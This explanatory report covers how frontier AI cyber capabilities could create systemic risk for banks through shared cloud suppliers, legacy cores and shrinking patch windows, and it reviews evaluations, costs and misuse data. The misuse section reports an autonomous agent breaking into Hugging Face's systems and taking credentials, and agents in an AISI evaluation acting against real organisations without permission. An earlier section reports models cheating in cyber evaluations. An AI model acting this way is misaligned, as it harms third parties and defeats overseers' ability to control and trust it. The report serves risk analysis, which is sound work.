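# Cyber risk to the financial system from frontier AI: cloud concentration and legacy systems

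## Banks, their computer systems and systemic cyber risk

Systemic cyber risk is the risk that a cyberattack or computer failure impairs the whole financial system and harms the wider economy. Financial authorities have worried about it for years. They are more worried now because frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can find software flaws and work out how to exploit them faster and more cheaply than human specialists.

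Banks are exposed in two ways. First, many of them use the same few cloud providers (companies that rent out computing, storage and software run in their own data centres) and buy programs from the same few software makers, so a flaw at one supplier can expose many banks at once. This danger is called concentration risk. Second, banks do much of their essential work on legacy systems, which are still in use but hard to change, support or secure because of their age. Either problem could affect people beyond the bank concerned, as the process of paying a bill shows.

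### From the phone to the central bank

When a customer of one British bank uses her phone to send £200 to a plumber with an account at another, the app confirms who she is and sends an instruction to her bank's servers. Those servers are among the parts of a bank more likely to be in a rented data centre. Forrester's *The New Major Cloud Adopters* describes how financial firms at first used the public cloud, meaning data centres that many unrelated customers share, for peripheral and customer-facing systems but not for core ones. The American bank Capital One departed from this practice in 2015, when it committed itself fully to Amazon Web Services.

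The instruction then passes through middleware, software that turns a request from a modern app into something a much older machine can process. This layer exists largely because banks did not want to disturb the core systems beneath it. For many years their strategy was to "freeze the core", as the consultancy Strategy& puts it in *Navigating the "Golden Twenties" of core system transformation*. Some banks also use a payment hub, a single platform that handles several kinds of payment, while others connect to payment systems directly from the core, according to the Kansas City Fed's *The Role of Core Banking Services Providers in Facilitating Instant Payments*. Outside companies sell much of this software.

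Next comes the core banking system, the software that holds the bank's accounts and records its transactions. It checks that the customer has £200 and deducts it from her balance. *Core Banking Systems and Options for Modernization* (Alcazar, Baird and colleagues, 2024) reports that many American banks and credit unions still use cores up to 40 years old. These run on mainframes, large central computers built for huge volumes of transactions, and years of patches and custom changes have made their parts dependent on one another. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Even AI can't take down the mainframe* reports that more than half of core banking applications at large and small banks in North America and Europe run on mainframes, though this is a rough estimate based on interviews with only 15 technologists.

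Whether a bank runs its own core system depends mostly on its size. Larger banks tend to keep the core in-house and adapt it to their needs. Most smaller banks buy the service from one of a few specialists. Fiserv, Jack Henry and FIS together served more than 70 percent of US banks surveyed in 2022, according to figures the Kansas City Fed collected. These companies are third-party providers, meaning outside firms that supply a bank with technology or services. Banks have moved their core systems to the cloud more slowly than their apps, but the US Treasury's *Treasury Cloud Report* mentions smaller institutions that run all their technology in the public cloud. Others use the cloud without having chosen to, because their suppliers have moved to it.

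The £200 has now left the customer's account, and her bank has to tell the plumber's bank through a payment system, a shared set of rules and technology for moving funds. Phone payments in Britain usually go through Faster Payments, which Pay.UK runs around the clock. The plumber's bank receives the message and credits his account almost immediately. But no money has yet moved between the two banks, so the customer's bank owes the plumber's bank £200.

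Banks settle that debt through accounts at the central bank, because a balance there carries no risk that the institution holding it will fail. The Bank of England's *Payment and settlement* explains that Faster Payments settles net three times each business day. If the customer's bank sent £50 million to other banks between settlements and received £47 million, it pays £3 million. Some net systems also require prefunding, which means each bank sets aside cash at the central bank equal to the most it may owe. The system uses that cash to complete settlement if the bank defaults.

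A card payment differs mainly in that Visa or Mastercard carries the message and settles in 24-hour cycles, with weekend cycles settled on the next business day. Britain uses CHAPS for very large sums and for house purchases. CHAPS settles every payment individually and at once, so no debts build up between banks that could go unpaid, but banks must keep more cash ready during the day. Sweden applies the same idea to small payments. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) gives a simplified example in which central bank money moves between the two banks as part of each instant payment.

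Financial firms settle with each other through shared systems known as financial market infrastructure. Examples include payment systems and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade. The Bank of England's settlement service handles around £800 billion a day, according to TechInformed's *Bank of England overhauls core payments system*.

How far a failure spreads depends on where along this route it happens. An app failure affects one bank's customers, who may still have a working card. A core system failure stops the whole bank, and possibly others, because several thousand institutions reach CHAPS only through one of its 30 or so direct participants. A failure of Faster Payments would affect every bank that uses it. During an outage at the central bank, the plumber would still get his £200, because banks exchange phone and card payments outside the settlement service,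 which need not be open at the time. But debts between banks would build up, and in a prefunded system each bank could keep making payments only until it reached its cap. The Bank of England keeps duplicate hardware at a second site and has the option of a third site that uses different technology.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical equipment, had one for 27 years. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could crash it remotely. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic found the flaw with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Until then, the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and so cannot yet have fixed. A working method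 of causing the crash is called an exploit. OpenBSD now has a patch, a software change that removes the flaw.

A patch protects only the machines that have it installed. A bank with an OpenBSD firewall stays vulnerable until its staff have tested and deployed the new version. The exposure window is the time during which a working exploit exists and a given system is still unpatched.

Banks cannot repair every flaw at once, so they need a way to rank them. Each publicly catalogued vulnerability gets an identifier, called a CVE, and a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). As Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mythos moment?*, the score approaches 10 when a flaw is easy to exploit, needs no special access and would do severe damage, such as giving an attacker full remote control of a machine. A score of nine or higher counts as critical. The OpenBSD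 flaw's score is raised because an attacker needs no account on the machine, but limited because the attacker can only crash the machine, not control it.

A CVSS score measures the severity of a flaw but doesn't account for a particular bank's circumstances. The same firewall crash might inconvenience one office but cut another off from the payment system. Banks therefore consider severity together with the likelihood of an attack and the harm it would do to them, and they fix the worst cases first. The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, describes this as standard practice across finance. It also identifies a weakness in this approach, since an attacker can chain several minor flaws, each low on the bank's list, into a serious one.

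### One firm, many firms, the whole system

The Board, an EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, distinguishes three situations. In the simplest, an attack affects only one firm. For example, criminals might lock a bank's files and demand a ransom, disrupting service to its customers for a week while other banks operate normally.

In the next kind of risk, attackers hit many firms independently. The Board calls this risk "systematic", but "multi-firm" is plainer and harder to confuse with "systemic". The incidents have no common cause, but their effects can add up. In one of the Board's hypothetical scenarios, criminals use AI tools to attack weakly defended institutions one at a time. Several crypto companies go bankrupt, one bank has to enter resolution (the official procedure for managing a bank's failure), and worried customers move their deposits from small banks to large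 ones, but the financial system keeps working throughout.

Harm from cyberattacks becomes systemic when the attacks hurt institutions collectively and impair the financial system's ability to function, for example by stopping payments across the economy or preventing trades from settling.

Shared suppliers complicate this scheme, because one attack can have many victims. In November and December 2023 about 60 American credit unions suffered outages after a ransomware attack on a single company, Ongoing Operations, which sold them cloud and business continuity services. Alcazar and colleagues record that case and another in which there was no attacker. In June 2021 a fault in a protective service from the cloud company Akamai disrupted three of Australia's four major banks. Both were common-mode failures, in which many firms fail at once from one shared cause. Neither turned into a financial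 crisis, so the number of institutions affected is a poor measure of systemic harm. What those institutions do, and whether others can do it for them, matters more. The European Systemic Risk Board singles out financial market infrastructures because they are hard to replace.

Most cyber incidents in finance have so far stayed within one firm. The Board attributes this more to the economics of attacking banks than to the strength of their defences. Finding a serious vulnerability in commercial software, building an exploit and adapting it to a particular target all took a lot of work by scarce specialists. Attacks rarely succeeded and seldom overlapped. A coordinated campaign against many institutions multiplied that work, and few attackers aimed at the system as a whole. Motive probably also helped, since a criminal gang that wants a ransom or a fraudulent transfer has little to gain from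 bringing down the payment system through which it expects to be paid. A hostile state might have more to gain from doing so, but it needed the same specialists.

Cheap automated expertise weakens several of these restraints on attackers at once. It doesn't change thieves' interest in a working payment system, but it could widen the range of attackers who don't share that interest.

### From a capable model to financial stress

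On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it would not release the model generally. The same day, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting about it, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quotes Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, as saying that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

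By July Bailey had put the concern more soberly. Important financial services depend on complex digital infrastructure and on technology that many firms share, so faster discovery and exploitation of flaws could have consequences for the whole system, he wrote to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026). Spelled out, the argument is a causal chain:

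1. An attacker gains the use of a capable model.
2. The model finds a weakness that many institutions share, or an old one that they cannot repair quickly.
3. Attacks through that weakness disrupt several institutions, or something they all rely on, at the same time.
4. The disruption causes financial stress, as payments fail to arrive and confidence drains away.

One step does not necessarily lead to the next. A model that breaks into a practice network may fail against a bank whose security staff are watching, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that the main British tests of these models included no active defenders. A shared weakness does no harm if everyone patches it in time. However, simultaneous disruption could occur without a successful attack. The same report warns that a large number of newly found vulnerabilities would force banks and suppliers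 to install patches faster and more often, causing more errors and outages, and that a supplier might shut down a shared service as a precaution.

The last step depends heavily on time. A bank that receives its payments a few hours late may barely notice, but if it was counting on the money to make its own payments, it has to find cash elsewhere or delay them, which passes the problem to the next bank. This is why the Bank of England (2025), in its policy on access to settlement accounts, describes disrupted payment systems both as a possible source of financial shocks, through shortages of ready cash and credit losses, and as a major channel through which shocks spread. If outages recur or nobody can say how bad they are, depositors may add to the strain by moving their money to wherever looks safer, including out of banks that haven't been attacked.

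## What frontier AI models can do in a cyberattack

Breaking into a company takes several steps, and AI models are better at some of them than at others. Attackers usually begin by studying the target from outside, then look for a way in, such as a vulnerability or a stolen password. The first machine they reach rarely holds what they want, so they gain wider permissions on it and move to other machines, which security specialists call lateral movement. They also set up another entry point in case someone closes the first. After that, they copy data, lock files for ransom or send themselves money. They try to avoid attracting attention throughout the attack.

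Aldasoro and colleagues argue that cyberattacks suit AI models unusually well. Nearly every step produces output a model can read, such as an error message or a log, which shows immediately whether the step worked. They think the turning point comes when a model can reliably link the steps and adapt them to a target with little human oversight, since a single exploit seldom gets an attacker very far.

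### Tests of single skills and of whole attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures individual skills with "capture-the-flag" tasks. Testers plant a vulnerability in a computer system and hide a short code, the flag, behind it. A model passes if it exploits the vulnerability and retrieves the flag. The hardest of the four difficulty levels, "expert", typically requires ten or more years of cybersecurity experience, and no model could complete a task at that level before April 2025.

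A year later, Claude Mythos Preview passed expert tasks 68.6 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed them 71.4 percent, according to the AISI figures that Aldasoro and colleagues use. This 2.8-point difference means little, because AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* puts Mythos Preview at 73 percent, 4.4 points above the other figure for that model.

AISI also measures these tasks by how long they take a human expert. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of task at which the best available models succeed this often had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above that trend, but AISI could not measure by how much because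 it did not have enough hard tasks. Its six longest tasks take an expert eight to twelve hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a deliberately low limit on how much text it could process.

Carrying out an attack requires more than solving separate puzzles, so AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines in four segments, to test this. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

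Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts when AISI first reported on it (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026), and three times in AISI's later results. By then AISI had also received a version of Mythos Preview from later in its development, which finished in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, some of Mythos Preview's improvement from three to six could be luck.

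The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's other test network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. This network centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The earlier version had failed there, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial part. Banks have much less operational technology than power companies, so the result matters to them mainly as a second example of a model completing a long attack.

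A real bank would be a harder target than either range. The ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms that would stop a real attack. The builders also made sure that the ranges could be completed. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" where the attacker already has access. "The Last Ones" also ends with control of the network, but a thief with that control at a bank would still have to get a payment past the bank's own checks.

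Cheating can also make a model's scores overstate its ability. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It said in May that it was developing ranges with active defences, but by late October it had announced no results from them on its blog.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. For each of 898 real vulnerabilities, the model received a description and an input that triggers the flaw. It had two hours to build an exploit that ran unauthorised commands and retrieved a hidden flag. A second AI agent checked that the exploit used the intended flaw, because models often found an easier one.

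The researchers first switched off standard defences, such as placing a program's data at random locations in memory so that attackers can't easily find it. Then they switched the defences on and reran the cases that had succeeded. The table shows how many working exploits Wang and colleagues counted.

| Kind of software (cases) | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
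|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520) | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser (185) | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Core of the Linux operating system (193) | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| All (898) | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Mythos Preview exploited about 17 percent of the flaws when there were no defences and 5 percent when there were. Old-fashioned protections stopped most of the exploits from both models. But 5 percent is a worrying rate if an attacker has many flaws to choose from and needs to exploit only one.

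The numbers may be too low. When the researchers allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits well after the second hour, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within 30 minutes. Mythos Preview also captured the flag in another 69 cases through a flaw other than the intended one. Some of the 898 vulnerabilities may not be exploitable.

However, the models had a large head start, because someone had already found each flaw and shown how to trigger it. The best results also come from Anthropic's own runs of its model, although academic researchers designed the test. The cases leave out Windows, phone operating systems and the mainframe software on which many core banking systems run, and nobody knows how often a model would succeed against a bank's oldest systems.

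### Models released since the spring

Mythos Preview is no longer the strongest model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Epoch AI, a research group, called its improvement on cyber benchmarks modest. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 matches or beats Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI put its model Astra in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for any model. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In tests led by experts, Astra found new vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and combined them into an exploit that let an attacker use a web page to run commands on the computer. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened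 operating system to gain full control of the machine.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* addresses one of the main objections to the spring tests, that their designers had planted the flaws or pointed to them. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave the model 226 tasks on current, off-the-shelf software and devices, with no planted vulnerability and no prepared route. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. During the tests, it found a zero-day, or previously unknown flaw, in a widely used open-source database. Anyone with network access to a server running the database could have used the flaw to run commands on the server and read data available to the database.

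Neither model solved any task in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system. Perhaps the two companies define "hardened" differently, or OpenAI's experts got better results from the model than Irregular did. In Irregular's browser test, one of the main protections was switched off, so the exploit alone could not have taken over a normally configured browser.

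In Irregular's smaller, self-contained tasks, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect average score both for attacking simulated networks and for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It scored 52 percent for evasion, which covers getting past defences unnoticed, compared with 51 percent for its predecessor. If this pattern holds more widely, models are improving fastest at the parts of an attack that the undefended ranges already measure, and much more slowly at evasion, which a bank's security team would make difficult. However, the evidence comes from a small set of tasks measured by one company.

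### How far behind open-weight models are

Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse customers, monitor what they do and close their accounts. These controls do not work with open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines, and which nobody can withdraw after release. Once open-weight models catch up with these companies' models, people will be able to use the same abilities without any AI company monitoring them, so banks have roughly until then to prepare.

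In July 2026, leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well on single tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few cyber ranges to test on. It also cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

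The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights later that month. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. Three months earlier, only Mythos Preview had finished it. On average, though, Kimi K3 reached step 17, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them finished seven times out of ten.

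The gap was wider in building exploits. On a test with 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the leading models ran their own commands in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. A bank can't rely on a single figure for how long open-weight models lag the frontier, because in the summer of 2026 they were closer to it at working through a badly defended network than at creating the exploits needed to enter a well-defended one.

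### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. They assume that an attack uses about 100 million tokens and multiply that by each model's price per token.

The BIS estimates of what an attempt costs look too high. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The BIS estimates are for different models, but the models don't differ enough to explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that an agent rereads the record of its earlier work at every step, and AI companies charge much less for text their systems have recently processed than for new text. If so, the BIS estimates apply the full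 rate to too many of the tokens.

These estimates understate the price of a successful attack, though, because some attempts fail. Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts, so at BIS prices each success would have cost about $17,000 to $33,000. At its later rate of six in ten, the figure falls to between $8,000 and $17,000. The cheapest models may never finish, so $1.19 may buy only an attempt that stalls partway. All these figures assume that the attacker is already inside an undefended network. Nobody has published a success rate against a bank with people monitoring its network, so nobody can calculate what a successful attack on such a bank would cost. A failed attempt there could also alert the bank, and the attackers could lose their initial access.

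In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues also report the cost of failed attempts, which allows a more careful estimate. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per case on average. It produced 120 working exploits across 898 cases, so each exploit cost about $260 with failures included. Only 21 exploits survived standard defences, and counting only those raises the figure to nearly $1,500 each, excluding the cost of the reruns.

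Whether Mythos Preview is cheaper than human specialists depends on whose prices are right. At BIS prices, one run on "The Last Ones" costs as much as 20 hours of work by an expert paid $250 to $500 an hour. The attacker would gain speed and the ability to start many attacks at once, but wouldn't save much money. At prices like AISI's, the model is much cheaper than the expert, and a criminal group could afford many failed attempts against weakly defended targets.

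### What attackers have done with AI so far

Much of the evidence on real misuse comes from AI companies, which can see only their own customers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted the users' actions by stage of attack. It found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages. It also concluded that the ability to coordinate AI tools now better distinguishes high-risk attackers from low-risk ones than technical skill does.

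Of the 832 banned accounts Anthropic studied, 560, or 67 percent, had used AI to write malicious software, but only 7 percent had used it for lateral movement, according to ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers*. The sample isn't representative, since Anthropic left out banned accounts it knew too little about, and the most careful attackers may never have been caught. The data also predate the announcement of Mythos Preview.

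Later cases are much the same. In September Anthropic published a report on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the cyberattacks in the report as cheaper, not new. None of the attacks involved Anthropic's strongest models. This could be because the restrictions on those models work, or because weaker models are good enough for criminals.

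The clearest example of an AI agent carrying out a whole intrusion did not involve a criminal. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found in July that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its production systems. The agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agent came from OpenAI, which says that agents meant to be working on ExploitGym had compromised another company's systems.

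In a similar incident during one of AISI's own cyber evaluations, agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through the software or services it gets from others. These incidents matter for banks because the targets were real. Hugging Face's security team noticed the intruder and used AI to analyse what it had done, but the agent had still obtained credentials.

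By the autumn, attacks by people were rising too. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen roughly eightfold. Many people suspect that AI was used in these breaches, but no one can confirm this from the count alone. On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

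Sceptics reply that very little of this is new except the pace. The British centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar ones, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws the same lesson from the Hugging Face case. It recommends isolating systems that run code and monitoring credentials, as security teams have been advised to do for years.

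This argument is good for the attacks recorded so far but weaker as a forecast, because even defenders who follow good practice can't patch a zero-day, and GPT-6 Astra found several. Isolation and monitoring could still limit what an attacker does after getting in.

The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is better evidence of what its safety filters do than of what the model can do without them. Epoch AI records another sceptical argument, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and yet its release brought no catastrophe. But the public got GPT-5.5 with safety filters, and when Wang and colleagues switched those filters on, the model made no progress towards an exploit in any of their standard runs. Its release therefore offers little reassurance about open-weight models, whose users can remove such protections.

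None of the attacks described here is a confirmed AI-assisted break-in at a bank, though criminals may have tried. Aldasoro and colleagues note that breach data contain more information about the type of incident than about the tools used, partly because attackers don't report themselves. A bank that lost money through a stolen password might never find out whether a person or a model wrote the email that tricked an employee into revealing it.

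## The shrinking time between a flaw's discovery and its use

For years a bank could take two weeks to install a patch and usually come to no harm, because attackers were slow too. They were slow partly because flaws were disclosed privately. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software maker and says nothing in public while the maker writes a patch. No law requires this silence, but for severe flaws it often lasts as long as 90 days, according to the European Systemic Risk Board. The silence protects banks only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, which becomes less likely as more people run capable models on the same code.

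Attackers also used to need days or weeks to build a working exploit, because when a flaw becomes public, there is often only a demonstration or a description of how an attack might work.

Banks used the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation to test and install patches. Staff work out which machines have the flaw, try the patch on a copy of the system, get approval and install it, often at night or on a weekend, when an interruption affects fewer customers. Regulators require much of this procedure because a bad change to a bank's software can do as much harm as an intruder.

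Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the software before and after the change to see roughly where the flaw was. Software makers can't deliver a patch to every customer while keeping it from every attacker. The Board warns that every patch can be reverse-engineered in this way and that current models do it consistently and very quickly. Until a bank installs the patch, it is therefore at greater risk than before the patch came out.

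### The exposure window

The length of the exposure window, W, depends on two times, both in days from the release of the patch:

W = max(0, time to patch − time to working exploit)

The "max" is there because a bank that patches before any exploit exists has a window of zero, not a negative one.

Suppose a bank patches in 14 days. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, the bank finishes 16 days before them and W is 0. If they need one day, W is 13 days. Attackers could cut their time from 30 days to 14 without exposing the bank, but each day they save after that adds a day of exposure. If attackers need only one day, halving the patching time to seven days would still leave the bank exposed for six days.

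Zero-days are worse. If attackers have a working exploit ten days before the patch comes out, the time to exploit is minus 10 days and W is 24 days. The bank can shorten the last 14 of those days by patching faster, but not the first ten.

An exploit time of one day is probably realistic for some flaws, but many others probably still take much longer, and a bank often can't tell which kind it has. The Board reports that frontier models can compress the whole process to well under a day. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes the change as "from weeks to minutes". That can't be true of most flaws, since even the best model in the ExploitGym tests built working exploits for only a minority of the known flaws it was given.

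### What records of real attacks show

The most dramatic evidence of faster exploitation is a chart in an IMF note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). The chart uses data from the website Zero Day Clock, which measures the time between a flaw's publication and the first confirmed attack that used it. The site's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives the figures behind the series. The means exclude the most extreme values.

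| Year in the flaw's CVE identifier | Exploited flaws counted | Median gap (days) | Mean gap (days) | Share exploited on or before the day of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 830 | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 304 | 31% |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 | 21 | 54% |
| 2026 (early months) | 44 | 0 | 2.4 | 68% |

These numbers exaggerate the trend. Attackers have had eight years to start using a flaw from 2018, and every late attack raises that year's average. The site last audited its figures in May, so a flaw from January 2026 could show a gap of only a few months. If attackers first use that flaw in 2030, it will raise the 2026 average, but it isn't in the data yet. The average would therefore fall over time even if attackers had not sped up.

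The early data are also thin. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, points out that hardly anyone tracked exploited flaws systematically in 2018, and that the date on a CVE record is often not the date when the flaw became public. A wrong date can make an ordinary flaw look like a zero-day. Zero Day Clock listed 320 zero-days for 2024, while the database Jericho works on listed 89. Jericho's employer sells that database, so he has an interest in the comparison, but a gap that large means at least one of the counts is badly wrong.

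VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) avoids the first problem by grouping flaws by when the company recorded their exploitation, regardless of their age. The median gap fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but the company's breakdown by age suggests that this reflects a smaller share of old flaws rather than faster attacks. In both periods, attackers had used about 38 or 39 percent of the flaws within a month of publication, while the share that were more than a year old fell from 36 percent to 30 percent. The share exploited by the day of publication also fell, from 28.93 percent to 23.43 percent.

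Rapid7, another security company, measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws, and found that the median had dropped from 8.5 days to 5. The medians range from zero to 80 days depending on how the gap is defined. The gap has probably shortened over the years, as the IMF paper claims, but the table above doesn't reliably show by how much, and none of these figures isolates the effect of AI. They also depend on when attacks are noticed, which can be weeks after an attacker has a working exploit.

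### When flaws arrive faster than staff can fix them

The exposure window describes one flaw at a time, but the same staff have to deal with all of them. If relevant flaws arrive faster than staff can fix them, a backlog builds and each new flaw waits longer.

Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven critical flaws published a day in 2018–21, 10 a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026.

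No bank has to fix all of these, since many are in software it doesn't use. An older study, Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2*, found only 34 percent of published flaws in any of the organisations it covered, so the share at a single bank should be well below that. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose one critical flaw in ten affects a particular bank and its staff can assess, test and patch 1.5 a day.

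At the 2022–25 rate, one relevant flaw arrives per day and the staff keep up. At an overall rate of 20 a day, two relevant flaws arrive daily and the backlog grows by half a flaw per day, reaching 45 after 90 days. If staff work in order of arrival, a new flaw waits 30 days before anyone starts on it. A bank that used to patch in 14 days now takes 44. With the exploit time unchanged at one day, the queue lengthens the bank's exposure window from 13 days to 43.

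The result depends heavily on the share of critical flaws assumed to be relevant. The same staff could keep up with the new rate if the share were below 7.5 percent, but would have been falling behind since 2022 if it were 20 percent. The model also overstates the work somewhat, because a single patch often fixes several flaws. A real bank would fix the most dangerous flaws first, leaving the lesser ones open for longer. That delay is also risky, because 30 percent of the flaws in VulnCheck's latest figures were over a year old when attackers were first known to use them.

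The jump from 10 to 20 is not reliable evidence of Mythos Preview's effect. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that counts also grow with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. Their last period covers only seven weeks. On 15 April, in the middle of that period, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the underlying database, stopped routinely adding its own severity score to flaws that already had one and put off analysing flaws it considers low priority (NIST, 2026). Scores before and after that date may therefore not be comparable. Submissions to the database had already risen by nearly a third in the first quarter, before Anthropic announced the model.

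A higher count of published flaws isn't necessarily bad news. The flaws were already in the software, and people often report them so that the maker can fix them. The count also leaves out flaws that attackers keep secret. A bank's workload, though, is about the same no matter who found a flaw or why, because its staff still have to install the patch.

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches provides better evidence of overload. Attackers most often got in by exploiting vulnerabilities, which accounted for 31 percent of breaches, while stolen or misused credentials accounted for 13 percent, as Crisanto and colleagues report. Verizon also looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. These flaws should be among the first that organisations fix, because attackers are known to use them. The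 organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of them in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop.

Organisations may have fixed about as many flaws as before, despite the drop to 26 percent. The median organisation had 11 such flaws to fix in the earlier year and, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, roughly 50 percent more in the later one. Taking 38 percent of 11 and 26 percent of about 16 gives around four fixed in each year. This estimate is crude because it applies an overall share to a median organisation, but it is consistent with capacity staying flat while the load grew.

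Repair capacity did grow over a longer period, but not by enough. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of repairs, and *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the result as a treadmill picking up speed. Over four years, the number of repair tickets that teams closed grew to 6.5 times its earlier level, yet the share of critical flaws still open after a week rose from 56 to 63 percent, according to daily.dev's summary of the Qualys analysis.

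AI can't explain much of this, because Verizon's data cover incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*). The data also cover all kinds of organisations, and banks may do better than average. But the data do show that many defenders were falling behind before the spring of 2026. In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession (The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*).

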